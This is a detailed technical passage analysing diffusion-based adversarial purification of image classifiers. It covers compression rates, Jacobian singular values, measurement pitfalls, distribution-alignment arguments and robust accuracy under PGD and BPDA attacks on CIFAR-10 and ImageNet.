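Graikos and colleagues measured the large gains most directly. They added noise to 100 validation images from ImageNet (a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes) at each of 19 noise levels, and tested three image generators trained on that dataset. They estimated the ten largest eigenvalues of each denoiser's Jacobian by repeatedly nudging the input and measuring how the output changed. Better generators had larger eigenvalues, especially in the early and middle stages of denoising, though the three models' denoising errors were nearly indistinguishable. Nudging a noisy input in different directions produced clearly different pictures from the better models but much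 the same picture from the weakest.

That fits the two-point example, where the steep slope at the midpoint keeps outputs from landing between the two data values. When Graikos and colleagues trained a denoiser on a two-dimensional mixture of Gaussians to have larger top eigenvalues, fewer samples fell between the clusters. They then tried two changes to the training of a small ImageNet model, one that strengthened its response along the leading directions and one that weakened its response to random perturbations. Each change improved the generated images, and combining them worked best, lowering a standard measure of the distance between generated and real images from 59.8 to 52.4. The moderate penalty on random perturbations left the ten largest eigenvalues unchanged.

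These models work on a compressed code of the image rather than its pixels, and the eigenvalues describe only one denoising step, so they can't be used as the gains of a CIFAR-10 purifier. But they do separate the average response to random perturbations from the response in the most sensitive directions, and the word "compression" can refer to either. A better generative model may shrink random perturbations more while responding more strongly in its few most sensitive directions, and an average over random perturbations would show only the first change.

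## How to measure compression

Of these two responses, the average one is much easier to measure. It takes only pairs of purifier runs, without any gradients, and Liu and Wei rest their case on it. In symbols, their compression rate is

$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{\|a'-a\|}{\|\eta\|}, \qquad a = f_\xi(x_0), \qquad a' = f_\xi(x_0+\eta)$$

Here $\eta$ is a random perturbation, $a$ is the anchor point, and $a'$ is the purified version of the perturbed image. Both runs use the same noise realisation $\xi$, and the bars stand for Euclidean length.

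### The procedure

For CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255, the measurement goes as follows.

1. Fix a noise realisation $\xi$. For DDPM this means every random draw, in the noising and in the denoising.
2. Purify the clean image $x_0$ with those draws. The output is the anchor point.
3. Pick each of the 3,072 values of $\eta$ uniformly between −8/255 and 8/255, and add $\eta$ to $x_0$.
4. Purify the perturbed image with the same draws.
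5. Divide the distance between the two outputs by the length of $\eta$.
6. Repeat with other perturbations, noise realisations and images, and average the ratios.

The first step needs the most care. Liu and Wei add the noise one step at a time, so a DDPM run at depth 100 makes about 200 random draws. They reset the random number generator before each draw, with a seed that depends on the run's base seed, the image's index, the step number and whether the step adds or removes noise. Each image therefore gets its own noise, which is the same every time the image is processed.

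They also process one image at a time, so a clean image and its perturbed copy get the same noise when the seed is fixed. With larger batches, a single call to the random number generator usually draws the noise for the whole batch. The two images would then get different noise if they were in the same batch, even with a fixed seed, unless the experimenter copied the noise from one to the other.

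The perturbation in step 3 has a typical length of $\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072/3}$, or 1.004, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Liu and Wei's PGD attacks at the same budget had an average length of 1.08, so the random noise is about as large as a real attack. They note that uniform noise isn't strictly isotropic (equally likely to point in any direction), but found that this makes a negligible difference for small perturbations. This is because, in the linear approximation, the average squared output distance depends only on the variances and correlations of the values in $\eta$, and independent uniform values match Gaussian ones in both.

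### Measurements on CIFAR-10

To separate the effect of the input from that of the noise, Liu and Wei took 50 test images, made 50 perturbed copies of each, and purified every copy under 50 seeds, producing 125,000 purified images. They then measured how far the images in each group lay from the group's centre.

| Group | Average distance from the centre |
|---|---|
| Perturbed copies before purification | 1.004 |
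| Purified, input varies and noise is fixed | 0.241 |
| Purified, noise varies and input is fixed | 3.282 |
| Purified, both vary | 3.288 |

With the noise fixed, the neighbourhood shrinks to about a quarter of its radius. With the noise free, the outputs spread to more than three times the original radius, and varying the input as well hardly adds to the spread. (An appendix table with these numbers has two of its column headings swapped, but the main text and the variances agree on which is which.)

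The variances come from a standard decomposition:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\xi}[f] = \mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\mathrm{Var}_x f_\xi(x)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\xi\big[\mathbb{E}_x f_\xi(x)\big]$$

The first term is the variance that different inputs cause under the same noise. The second is the variance that the noise causes by moving the whole neighbourhood. Liu and Wei put the first at about 1/170 of the second. The distances differ by a factor of only about 14 (0.241 against 3.282), because variance is a squared distance.

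The ratio of 1/170 depends on the size of the perturbations. Perturbations a quarter as large would cause a sixteenth of the input variance and leave the noise variance unchanged, so the ratio would drop to about 1/2,700. Even at 1/170, nobody could see the compression in an experiment with free noise. Liu and Wei also found that the noise dominates the direction in which the purifier moves an image. Those directions had an average correlation of 0.93 across perturbed copies under shared noise, but only 0.22 for the same input under different noise.

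The table below lists the compression rates of the three samplers at depth 100. The last column is calculated from the rate, as shown after the table.

| Sampler | Compression rate | Standard deviation | Most directions that could escape compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse-only | 0.195 | 0.046 | 117 |
| DDPM | 0.231 | 0.046 | 164 |
| DDIM | 0.281 | 0.048 | 243 |

For moderate perturbations, the compression rate barely depends on perturbation size. For DDPM it is 0.230 at 2/255, 0.231 at 8/255 and 0.239 at 16/255. This is expected of a nearly linear function, because doubling a small perturbation roughly doubles the output distance, leaving their ratio nearly unchanged. At 32/255 the linear approximation has begun to fail, and the rate rises to 0.268. The base seed matters even less, with three seeds giving 0.2306, 0.2309 and 0.2312.

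This stability is good evidence that the average is a real property of the purifier and the images, but weaker evidence that the purifier is linear in the directions an attacker would choose. If the purifier were strongly nonlinear along a few dozen of the 3,072 directions, random perturbations would have such small components in those directions that the average might not change.

Depth affects the rate far more than either. The DDPM rate is 0.552 at depth 10 and 0.185 at depth 300, with most of the fall in the first hundred steps. For reverse-only sampling, the rate falls until about depth 200, rises until about 700, and then falls again. The second fall doesn't help a defender, because at such depths the purifier often turns the picture into one of a different class. The rate doesn't reflect this change because it compares the two outputs only with each other, not with the original picture.

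### What the average hides

In the linear approximation, the output distance is the length of $J_\xi\eta$. If the values of $\eta$ are independent with variance $s^2$, the expected squared length of $J_\xi\eta$ is $s^2\|J_\xi\|_F^2$, where $\|J_\xi\|_F^2$ is again the sum of the squared entries of the Jacobian. (Graikos and colleagues used the same identity to turn random nudges into a training penalty.) The expected squared length of $\eta$ itself is $s^2 d$, with $d = 3072$. So, to a good approximation,

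$$\mathrm{CR} \approx \frac{\|J_\xi\|_F}{\sqrt d} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i^2},$$

where $g_1,\dots,g_d$ are the singular values, the gains along the 3,072 perpendicular input directions. The compression rate is their root mean square.

A rate of 0.231 therefore fixes the sum of the squared gains at $3072 \times 0.231^2$, or about 164, but not how that sum is distributed across directions. Every direction could have a gain of 0.231. Alternatively, 164 directions could have a gain of 1 and the other 2,908 a gain of zero, or a single direction could have a gain of nearly 13 and the rest zero. The compression rate is the same in all three cases, but an attacker who could place a perturbation of length 1 in any direction would deliver one of length 0.231 to the classifier in the first case, 1 in the second and nearly 13 in the third.

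Liu and Wei's Gaussian simulation is a worked case of the uneven kind. After its 100 steps, a difference in any of the 40 manifold directions keeps $0.999^{100}$, or 0.905, of its length, while a difference in any of the other 3,032 is practically gone. The compression rate of the whole run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{40 \times 0.905^2 + 3032 \times 0^2}{3072}} \approx 0.10.$$

No direction in the simulation has a gain close to 0.10, so using the rate to predict the effect on a perturbation confined to the 40 manifold directions would give an answer that is wrong by a factor of nine. With 200 manifold directions instead of 40, the simulation's rate would be 0.231, the same as the real DDPM purifier's.

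The real purifier also compresses unevenly. Liu and Wei computed the singular values of its Jacobian for 50 CIFAR-10 samples. More than 90% were below 0.25, which strongly supports the claim that the purifier compresses most directions. But 1.3% were above 1, so it enlarges perturbations in about 40 directions per image. Those 40 account for at least a quarter of the total of 164, and more if their singular values are well above 1.

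The same arithmetic suggests that measuring more images improves the precision of the average more than adding perturbations to each one. If the surviving length came evenly from 164 directions, the rate would vary by only about 5% between random perturbations of the same image. The standard deviation in the DDPM measurements is 20% of the mean, so most of the variation would come from differences between images and between noise realisations.

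### Measuring individual gains

To learn the gain in one chosen direction $v$, with $v$ of length 1, one needs the product $J_\xi v$. A finite difference is the simplest way to get it:

$$J_\xi v \approx \frac{f_\xi(x_0+hv)-f_\xi(x_0)}{h}$$

This calculation is the same as the one for the compression rate, except that the direction is chosen instead of random. The step $h$ must be small enough that the purifier is nearly linear over that distance, and large enough that rounding errors from a hundred network evaluations are small compared with the difference being measured.

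The alternative is automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to every operation in the program. It doesn't require choosing $h$, but it uses much more memory. *On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) compares it with finite differences on SwinIR, an image-restoration network. Finding one leading direction for a patch of 80 × 92 pixels took 12 GB with automatic differentiation and 2 GB with finite differences. The two directions typically had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 after 50 rounds. These measurements were for a single pass through one network, whereas a purifier at depth 100 chains a hundred passes.

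Finding the largest gain requires a search. The usual method, power iteration, starts from a random direction and repeatedly applies the Jacobian and then its transpose. Each round stretches the components with large gains more than the others, so the direction turns towards the most sensitive one. Hen, Tirer and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems*, give a recipe with 15 rounds:

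$$u_k = J v_k, \qquad z_k = J^{\top}u_k, \qquad g_{\max}\approx\|z_k\|^{1/2}, \qquad v_{k+1} = \frac{z_k}{\|z_k\|}$$

They applied it to single denoising steps, but the same four formulas work for a complete purifier with fixed noise. Power iteration approaches the largest gain from below. If several dozen directions have similar gains, 15 rounds may not isolate the top direction, but the estimated gain should still be close to the largest. The denoiser's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. The result is a lower bound on this constant, not an upper bound as Hen and colleagues describe it, because another input may have a larger gain.

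Graikos and colleagues use a shortcut that leaves out the transpose. They apply only the Jacobian, to ten directions at once for ten rounds, using finite differences with a step of 1. This requires only forward runs of the network. However, it finds eigenvalues, which equal the gains only if the Jacobian is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. An ideal denoiser's Jacobian meets both conditions because it is proportional to a covariance. Hen and colleagues checked a trained ImageNet denoiser on 50 images per noise level and found that its Jacobian deviates significantly from symmetry. The smallest eigenvalue of its symmetric part was also negative, so nudging the input in some directions moves the output partly the opposite way. The Jacobian of a small network that they trained on a synthetic mixture of Gaussians differed from the exact Jacobian in the same ways, which suggests that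 training is the cause.

For a complete purifier the shortcut is riskier still. Its Jacobian is the product of about a hundred single-step Jacobians, and a product of symmetric matrices is usually not symmetric. In an extreme case, a purifier for images with two pixel values might turn any change in the second value into a fivefold change in the first, and ignore changes in the first:

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

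Both eigenvalues of $J$ are zero, so applying $J$ twice gives zero for every starting direction. The largest gain is 5, and applying $J^{\top}J$ finds it in one step.

To find more than the top gain, researchers can run the search on several directions at once, keeping them perpendicular. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) gives an algorithm that computes the top $k$ singular values in smaller batches.

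Measuring all the gains requires perturbing the image along 3,072 directions and assembling the results into a matrix, whose singular values are the gains. *Manifolds, Random Matrices and Spectral Gaps* (2024) recommends making the directions perpendicular first, because independent random directions overlap by chance, and the overlaps distort the singular values and can hide gaps in the spectrum. Its method also divides all singular values by the largest and in most cases discards the first because it diverges, which the paper attributes to the training of the network. Neither step suits the study of attacks, because the division removes the difference between a purifier that shrinks everything and one that shrinks nothing, and the discarded value is the gain most useful to an attacker.

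One can also run PGD against the purifier and classifier together and compute the compression rate of the perturbation it finds. This measures the gain for that attack, which may be below the largest gain because the perturbation must also be in a direction that affects the classifier's output, and because a weak attack may miss the worst directions. In Liu and Wei's experiments with DDPM at depth 100, perturbations from successful attacks kept 0.989 of their length on average, compared with 0.231 for random noise.

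The costs for one image and one noise realisation compare as follows, with a compression rate that averages ten perturbations.

| Quantity | Work | Needs gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Compression rate | 11 purifications | No |
| Largest gain, 15 rounds | 15 products with $J$ and 15 with $J^\top$ | Yes |
| Gain along a 40-step PGD attack | 40 gradients and 2 purifications | Yes |
| All 3,072 gains, by finite differences | 3,073 purifications | No |

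Liu and Wei's PGD attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took about 24 hours on a single graphics card, or about a minute and a half per image. Estimating the largest gain with fifteen rounds of power iteration should take about half a minute per image on the same card. A few hundred images would then take a few hours, so there is little reason to report a compression rate without the largest gain.

Inaccurate gradients would spoil power iteration just as they would spoil an attack. Kassis and colleagues name them as one of two reasons why earlier work overrated diffusion purifiers. The search needs gradients because finite differences can't supply the product with the transpose, but one can check its result without gradients. To do so, one can perturb the clean image slightly along the direction that the search returns, purify both images with the same noise, and divide the distance between the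 outputs by the distance between the inputs. If the step is small enough, this ratio is a lower limit on the largest gain, however the direction was found.

### Errors and how to spot them

Most mistakes in measuring compression leave a recognisable trace in the numbers.

If the two runs use different noise, the distance between the outputs is mainly the distance between two anchor points. Given the spread of 3.282, that distance should be about $\sqrt2 \times 3.282$, or 4.6, and the apparent compression rate at 8/255 would also be about 4.6. At 2/255 the rate would be about 18, because the output distance stays the same while the input distance falls to a quarter. A ratio that doubles whenever the perturbation halves shows that something other than the perturbation separates the outputs. A quicker test is to purify the same image twice, which should give identical outputs up to rounding.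 This test should use DDPM, because code that fixes the noise only in the forward process will pass with DDIM, which draws no noise in the reverse process.

Measuring from the clean image instead of the anchor point gives a similar result. The numerator is then $\|f_\xi(x_0+\eta)-x_0\|$, which includes the distance that the purifier moves the clean image. The apparent rate is about 3.6 at 8/255 and, as with unfixed noise, grows as the perturbation shrinks. Repeated runs give matching outputs, though, which distinguishes this mistake from unfixed noise. Setting $\eta$ to zero exposes both mistakes, because the numerator should then be zero.

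Perturbations that are too large have a milder effect. The rate drifts as the size increases, as it did between 16/255 and 32/255. Measuring at several sizes can show whether there is a range over which the rate is flat. If that range ended below the attack's budget, the Jacobian would be a poor guide to the attack. Clipping the perturbed image to the valid pixel range but still dividing by the length of the original perturbation makes the compression look slightly stronger than it is. The divisor should be the distance between the two images that entered the purifier.

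Mixing norms can make compression look like expansion. The attack budget limits the largest change to any pixel value, but the compression rate uses Euclidean length. Dividing the output radius of 0.241 by the budget of 8/255 gives a meaningless 7.7. Using the largest change for both input and output is consistent but gives a different number from the Euclidean rate. Uniform noise has no extreme values, while the output difference mixes many inputs and probably has a few. If the output difference were roughly Gaussian, its largest value would be about 3.6 times its typical one, and the ratio would be near 0.5 for the same purifier that has a Euclidean rate of 0.24.

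Mixing pixel scales also distorts the measured rate. Diffusion models usually work on a scale from −1 to 1 and classifiers on one from 0 to 1. Measuring the output distance on the first scale and the input distance on the second doubles the rate, and the opposite mix halves it. The tests above will not detect either error, because it is the same for every perturbation size and doesn't show up when $\eta$ is zero. Replacing the purifier with a function that returns its input unchanged will reveal it, because the measured rate should then be exactly 1.

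## Does purification bring an image closer to the clean original?

The oldest explanation of the defence comes from Nie and colleagues, who described their method as a way to "recover the clean image". Taken literally, this means the purified image should be closer to the clean image than the attacked image was. Measuring distances from the clean image is the right way to test this, although compression rates have to be measured from the anchor point.

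### Distances in pixels

Liu and Wei attacked the first 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with PGD at 8/255, purified them at depth 100, and compared them with the clean originals before and after purification.

| Sampler | Distance before | Distance after | Structural similarity before | Structural similarity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM | 1.08 | 3.6 | 0.965 | 0.796 |
| Reverse-only | 1.15 | 3.1 | 0.965 | 0.837 |
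| DDIM | 1.08 | 2.8 | 0.964 | 0.869 |

All three samplers move the attacked image farther from the clean original. If the Euclidean distance is spread evenly over the 3,072 pixel values, each value differs from the original by about 5 levels after the attack and about 17 after DDPM purification. Euclidean distance can mislead, since shifting a picture sideways by one pixel changes it a lot numerically but is hardly visible. Liu and Wei therefore also computed the structural similarity index, which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical images, and found that purification lowered it.

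The result doesn't depend on the attack. Purified images ended up at a distance of 3.6 to 3.7 from the originals under BPDA, BPDA with EOT, and PGD-EOT. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and depth 150, purification also increased the average distance, from 3.5 to 17.7. That experiment used only 200 images and BPDA, because full gradients took too much computation.

In the random-noise control, images with uniform noise at 8/255 start at a distance of 1.00 from the clean image and end at 3.60 after purification, almost exactly the same final distance as the attacked images. The purifier therefore moves any image in the neighbourhood, including the clean one, regardless of whether it was attacked.

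The result is compatible with compression, because the neighbourhood can shrink around an anchor point that lies far from the original. At this budget, random noise comes out of the purifier with a length of about 0.24. If this remainder is roughly perpendicular to the anchor point's displacement from the original, a displacement of 3.59 gives the measured total distance of 3.60, while a purifier that let the entire perturbation through would give 3.73. The measurements therefore rule out a literal return to the original, but they barely distinguish a purifier that removes three quarters of a perturbation from one that removes none.

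The random spread of 3.28 between runs with different noise accounts for about five sixths of the squared distance from the original. Averaging the outputs over many noise realisations would still leave the result about 1.5 from the original, farther than the perturbed image was before purification.

For large enough noise, purification does bring the image closer:

| Uniform noise | Distance before | After noising | After purification |
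|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 1.00 | 8.98 | 3.60 |
| 32/255 | 4.02 | 9.70 | 3.82 |
| 64/255 | 8.03 | 11.72 | 5.26 |
| 128/255 | 16.05 | 17.62 | 9.31 |

Liu and Wei's supplement labels the second and third rows 16/255 and 32/255, which can't be right. The length of uniform noise is proportional to its level, so the starting distances of 4.02 and 8.03 correspond to 32/255 and 64/255, which are also the levels listed in their text. The same mistake seems to explain their remark that shrinkage begins beyond 16/255. It probably begins just below 32/255, nearly four times the usual attack budget.

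### Why even an ideal purifier moves the image

Liu and Wei suggest that clean images may not lie at local peaks of the density the diffusion model has learned. A simpler reason to expect the movement applies even to a perfect model.

Given a noised image $x_t$, the DDPM sampler with exact scores and small steps draws its output at random from the posterior distribution of clean images. The real clean image is another draw from that posterior, as far as anyone could tell from $x_t$ alone. Two independent draws from a distribution differ, in expected squared distance, by twice its total variance. With the covariance formula for the ideal denoiser, this gives

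$$\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x_0)-x_0\|^2 = 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x_0\mid x_t) = 2\,v\,d\,\bar g,$$

where $\bar g$ is the denoiser's average gain. At depth 100, $v\,d$ is about 88 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. In the Gaussian model $\bar g$ equals the squared compression rate of DDIM, or $0.281^2 \approx 0.079$. The predicted distance is then $\sqrt{2\times 88\times 0.079}$, about 3.7, and the measured one is 3.6.

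This is a surprisingly good match for a prediction that uses none of the distance measurements. It suggests that the anchor's displacement and the gains around it both come from the uncertainty about the clean image that remains after noising. The Gaussian model also predicts that DDIM moves the image between 71% and 100% as far as DDPM does, depending on the gains, and the measured figure is 77%.

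A better denoiser wouldn't change the conclusion much. The posterior average is the best possible guess from a single noised image, and its typical error would be about 2.5, which is smaller than the DDPM distance by a factor of $\sqrt2$. If the trained network is close to ideal, noising to depth 100 destroys too much detail for any method to get back within 1.08 of the original on average.

This doesn't contradict anything Nie and colleagues proved. Their upper bound on the distance to the clean image has two terms that grow with depth, and one of them is already about 13 at this setting.

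### Recovering the class

A defender needs only the right label, not the original pixels. On Liu and Wei's 1,000 images, the classifier was right on 94.8% of the clean originals and about 86% of their purified versions. It therefore still recognizes the right kind of object in most purified images, even though they are more than three times as far from the originals as attacked images are. Nie and colleagues also aimed to preserve what they called label semantics, and pixel distances can't show that purification fails to do so.

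However, the drop of about nine percentage points is real. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, a 2025 analysis, argues on theoretical grounds that existing purifiers disrupt the meaning of images more than necessary.

Recovery of the class has a different weakness as an explanation of robustness. It is close to circular, because saying that attacked images get their correct class back is just saying that the defence works. We still need to explain why the classifier stops making the error, and the second of the older explanations addresses that question.

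### What the alignment theorem implies

Nie and colleagues compare two populations, clean images with density $p$ and attacked images with density $q$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how different they are:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\int p(x)\,\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

It is zero only if the populations are identical. If $p_t$ and $q_t$ are the densities after noising both populations to depth $t$, the theorem is

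$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\le 0,$$

with equality only when $p_t = q_t$. Nie and colleagues take this to mean that the noise washes out the perturbation. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, go a step further and conclude that the denoised images are likely to be similar.

The theorem is correct, but it only weakly supports either conclusion. For example, noising to depth 100 turns a photograph and its attacked copy, 1.08 apart, into two Gaussian clouds. The KL divergence between the clouds is $\|\delta\|^2/(2v)$, or about 20 once $\delta$ and $v$ are on the same pixel scale. Their centres are more than six standard deviations apart, so someone who had both images could tell which one a noised picture came from with an error rate below 0.1%. The noise on any one pixel value is much larger than the attacker's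 change to it, but the evidence adds up over all 3,072 values. The populations as a whole may be much harder to tell apart, because an observer doesn't know which photograph to compare with.

A fall in KL divergence is also easy to achieve. By the data processing inequality, no procedure that treats clean and attacked images alike can increase it. This is true even of blurring every image or replacing every image with a grey square. *NADD* (2026), which proposes a different purifier, raises the related objection that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the reconstructed image belongs to the original class. The distributions of clean and attacked images could match perfectly after purification even if half the cats had become dogs, provided that this happened equally to clean and attacked cats.

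The theorem's biggest limitation is that it can't account for any protection that survives when the attacker knows the noise. Once $\epsilon$ is fixed, noising an image only multiplies it by a constant and adds a known array. Both operations are reversible, so the KL divergence between the two populations is the same after noising as before.

### Distances between populations, measured

Liu and Wei looked for evidence of alignment with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a standard score for image generators. One passes two sets of images through a trained network, fits a Gaussian to each set of features, and computes

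$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu-\nu\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(A+B-2(AB)^{1/2}\big),$$

where $\mu,\nu$ are the two means and $A,B$ the covariances. They also used CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, and measured how far apart an image and its clean original are in CLIP's features. In the last column below, a positive number means that purification brought the attacked image closer to the original in those features.

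| Sampler and depth | Fixed-noise robust accuracy | FID to clean images | Reduction in CLIP distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPM, 10 | 0.1% | 0.245 | 0.029 |
| DDPM, 50 | 8.6% | 0.154 | 0.008 |
| DDPM, 100 | 23.7% | 0.140 | −0.016 |
| DDPM, 150 | 35.3% | 0.139 | −0.033 |
| Reverse-only, 10 | 0.6% | 0.192 | 0.046 |
| Reverse-only, 20 | 3.5% | 0.150 | 0.036 |
| Reverse-only, 50 | 18.5% | 0.161 | 0.010 |
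| Reverse-only, 100 | 34.9% | 0.184 | −0.014 |
| Reverse-only, 150 | 43.0% | 0.201 | −0.027 |
| DDIM, 100 | 10.9% | 0.145 | 0.001 |

Alignment does not seem to explain robust accuracy well, since the rank correlation between FID and robust accuracy is only about −0.3 over the ten settings. DDPM alone fits the explanation, because its FID falls as robust accuracy rises. But with reverse-only sampling, FID gets steadily worse from depth 20 to depth 150, while robust accuracy climbs from 3.5% to 43.0%. At depth 100, DDPM and DDIM have nearly the same FID, although DDPM has more than twice the robust accuracy.

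Liu and Wei conclude that neither FID nor CLIP distance has a consistent monotonic relation with robustness, but this understates the pattern for CLIP. The rank correlation between the reduction in CLIP distance and robust accuracy is about −0.9, so the purifiers that leave images *farther* from the originals in CLIP's features are usually more robust. Deeper purification probably increases both the distance and the robustness, since moving away from the original is not itself a plausible cause of robustness.

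FID is weaker evidence for a claim about KL divergence than the table suggests, partly because FID depends only on means and covariances. *FLD+* (2024), which proposes an alternative score, gives the example of a single Gaussian and a mixture of four Gaussians with the same overall mean and covariance. The FID between them is 0, but their KL divergence is positive because the distributions differ.

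Small samples are another problem for FID. In *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, Chong and Forsyth (2019) showed that the expected FID of a finite sample differs from the true value by an amount that depends on the generator, so using the same number of images for each generator doesn't make the comparison fair. In an experiment in *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018), the estimate from 10,000 images was about 8.1 when the true value was 0. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) also describes the bias as substantial in high dimensions. Liu and Wei had only 1,000 images, so they used 768 features per image.

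The bias may be smaller here than those results imply. The clean reference set probably consists of the same 1,000 photographs. If so, much of the sampling error cancels, and a perfect purifier would score exactly 0. Still, the gap between 0.140 and 0.145 is too small to interpret. The kernel inception distance, which *Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced, is unbiased and would be a better score for repeating the comparison.

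Even if they were exact, Liu and Wei's FID scores would not contradict the theorem. The theorem concerns noised clean images and noised attacked images, whereas Liu and Wei compared purified attacked images with untouched clean ones. If a purifier changes every image in the same way, their FID can rise while the two noised populations become more similar. The scores are evidence against the looser idea that a purifier protects a classifier by making attacked images resemble ordinary clean ones.

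### Maps of how purifiers respond

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (July 2026) examined the question location by location in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They studied simple filters, JPEG compression and several diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure at depth 150, on 100 photographs from an ImageNet-compatible set.

For each photograph they ran the purifier ten times on the clean image and averaged the outputs to get a baseline. They then raised or lowered every pixel value at random by 16 levels, averaged ten purifications of the result, and subtracted the baseline. After five such perturbations, they gave each location one of three labels:

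- *purified*, if the output never changed by more than 2 levels
- *smooth*, if it changed by more than 2 levels every time and always in the same direction, although the input had gone both up and down
- *sensitive*, in all other cases

They found fewer purified locations than smooth ones, and concluded that purification rarely reverses a perturbation and more often suppresses or redirects it. They based this on pictures of the maps and gave no percentages. In separate maps for clean inputs, the filters and JPEG left the image nearly unchanged, but the diffusion purifiers altered it in structured ways. The result for clean inputs agrees well with Liu and Wei's displaced anchor points.

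The first is harder to interpret. The baseline is the purified clean image, not the clean image, so even a "purified" location may not have returned to its original value. The purifier's randomness is a more serious problem. On ImageNet at the same depth, Liu and Wei's distances correspond to a movement of 10 to 12 levels per pixel value. If most of that is random, as it is on CIFAR-10, two ten-run averages would typically differ by four to five levels even without a perturbation, which is more than twice the threshold.

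All five comparisons also share one baseline, so an error in the baseline shifts all five differences in the same direction and makes the location look smooth. If the errors were Gaussian and of this size, and the purifier ignored the perturbation, roughly one location in eight would count as smooth and only about one in a hundred as purified. The imbalance that Wang and colleagues saw in the diffusion maps could therefore come partly from leftover noise. Fixing the noise realisation would remove this problem and reduce the number of purifications per image from 60 to six.

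## How much protection remains when the noise is held fixed

DDPM compresses more than DDIM and also uses more randomness, so either could explain why its robust accuracy is higher. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, measured robust accuracy at depth 100 as 45.8% for DDPM and 41.2% for DDIM. Their attacker did not know which noise the defender would draw, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference comes from compression.

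The compression rate describes one function, $f_\xi$. To find out whether it explains robustness, one has to attack that same function, which means giving the attacker the noise realisation $\xi$. The share of images that survive is the fixed-noise robust accuracy. Liu and Wei write the ordinary figure as this share plus a remainder:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{fixed-noise robust accuracy} + \text{randomness residual}$$

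The equation only defines the residual, but it separates fixed-noise accuracy from the residual, and ordinary evaluations mix the two. The compression hypothesis is about the first term, fixed-noise accuracy. A purifier that compressed nothing and shifted every image by a large random pattern could have a large residual and a fixed-noise accuracy of zero.

### How the estimates fell

The estimated robust accuracy of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has fallen by about 25 percentage points since 2022, although the defence is the same. Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% using AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. They computed gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation backwards instead of storing every denoising step. These gradients are exact in theory, but in practice their accuracy depends on the numerical solver.

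Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, backpropagated directly through a surrogate purifier that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps and so fits in memory. Robust accuracy was 46.84% with 200 PGD steps and 20 noise draws per step, compared with 74.38% when the attack used adjoint gradients.

Li and colleagues avoided the approximation with gradient checkpointing. Their program keeps only the intermediate images from the purification and recomputes each denoising step when the backward pass reaches it. This gives exact gradients but takes more computing time. They measured 45.83%, against 51.13% when they ran Lee and Kim's attack themselves. Doubling the noise draws to 40 gave 45.64%, and doubling the PGD steps to 400 gave 46.16%. Both results differ from 45.83% by less than the variation between repeated runs.

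Two other groups that used exact gradients got results reasonably close to this. Liu and colleagues measured 48.93%, also with 200 steps and 20 draws. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured 43.53% with 100 steps and 20 draws. Each group used between 510 and 1,024 images, so sampling error alone is around two points.

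Some of the earlier overestimates came from software bugs. Liu and colleagues found that the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences accepted a perturbation as successful after a single wrong label, so a weak perturbation could pass because of one unlucky draw and then fail in the final test. Fixing this lowered DiffPure's score under AutoAttack from 62.11% to 56.25%. Kassis and colleagues found a subtler error in implementations that probably rely on a popular library for stochastic differential equations. The library rounds the time values, so the backward pass can call the network at slightly different times from the forward pass, which corrupts the gradient.

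BPDA is much weaker than any of these attacks. Robust accuracy under BPDA was about 81% in Lee and Kim's experiments and in those of Li and colleagues. Wang and colleagues, who mapped how purifiers respond to perturbations, attribute the weakness to the large changes a diffusion purifier makes even to clean images.

The Jacobian explains BPDA's weakness more directly. If $h$ is the classifier's gradient at the purified image, the attacker's true gradient is $J_\xi^\top h$, but BPDA uses $h$ alone. BPDA would be exact for any purifier whose Jacobian was the identity, even one that moved every image a long way. The real purifier shrinks changes in most directions to less than a quarter of their size and enlarges them in about 40, so BPDA uses much of its perturbation budget on changes that the purifier then removes. Compression therefore weakens BPDA, and a high score under BPDA is poor evidence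 that compression protects against better attacks.

### Two experiments with known noise

Liu and colleagues varied what the attacker knew about the noise. They purified the first 1,024 CIFAR-10 images with DDPM at depth 100 and attacked with 20 PGD steps, averaging over 10 draws of whatever noise the attacker did not know. Without the purifier, the classifier was right on 95.12% of the clean images and on none of them under attack.

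| What the attacker knows besides the model | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None of the noise | 47.27% |
| The noise added before denoising | 45.41% |
| The noise added during denoising | 35.25% |
| All of the noise | 16.80% |

An attacker gains about 2 points from knowing the forward noise, 12 from knowing the reverse noise, and 30 from knowing both. Either source of noise evidently provides a good deal of protection even when the attacker knows the other.

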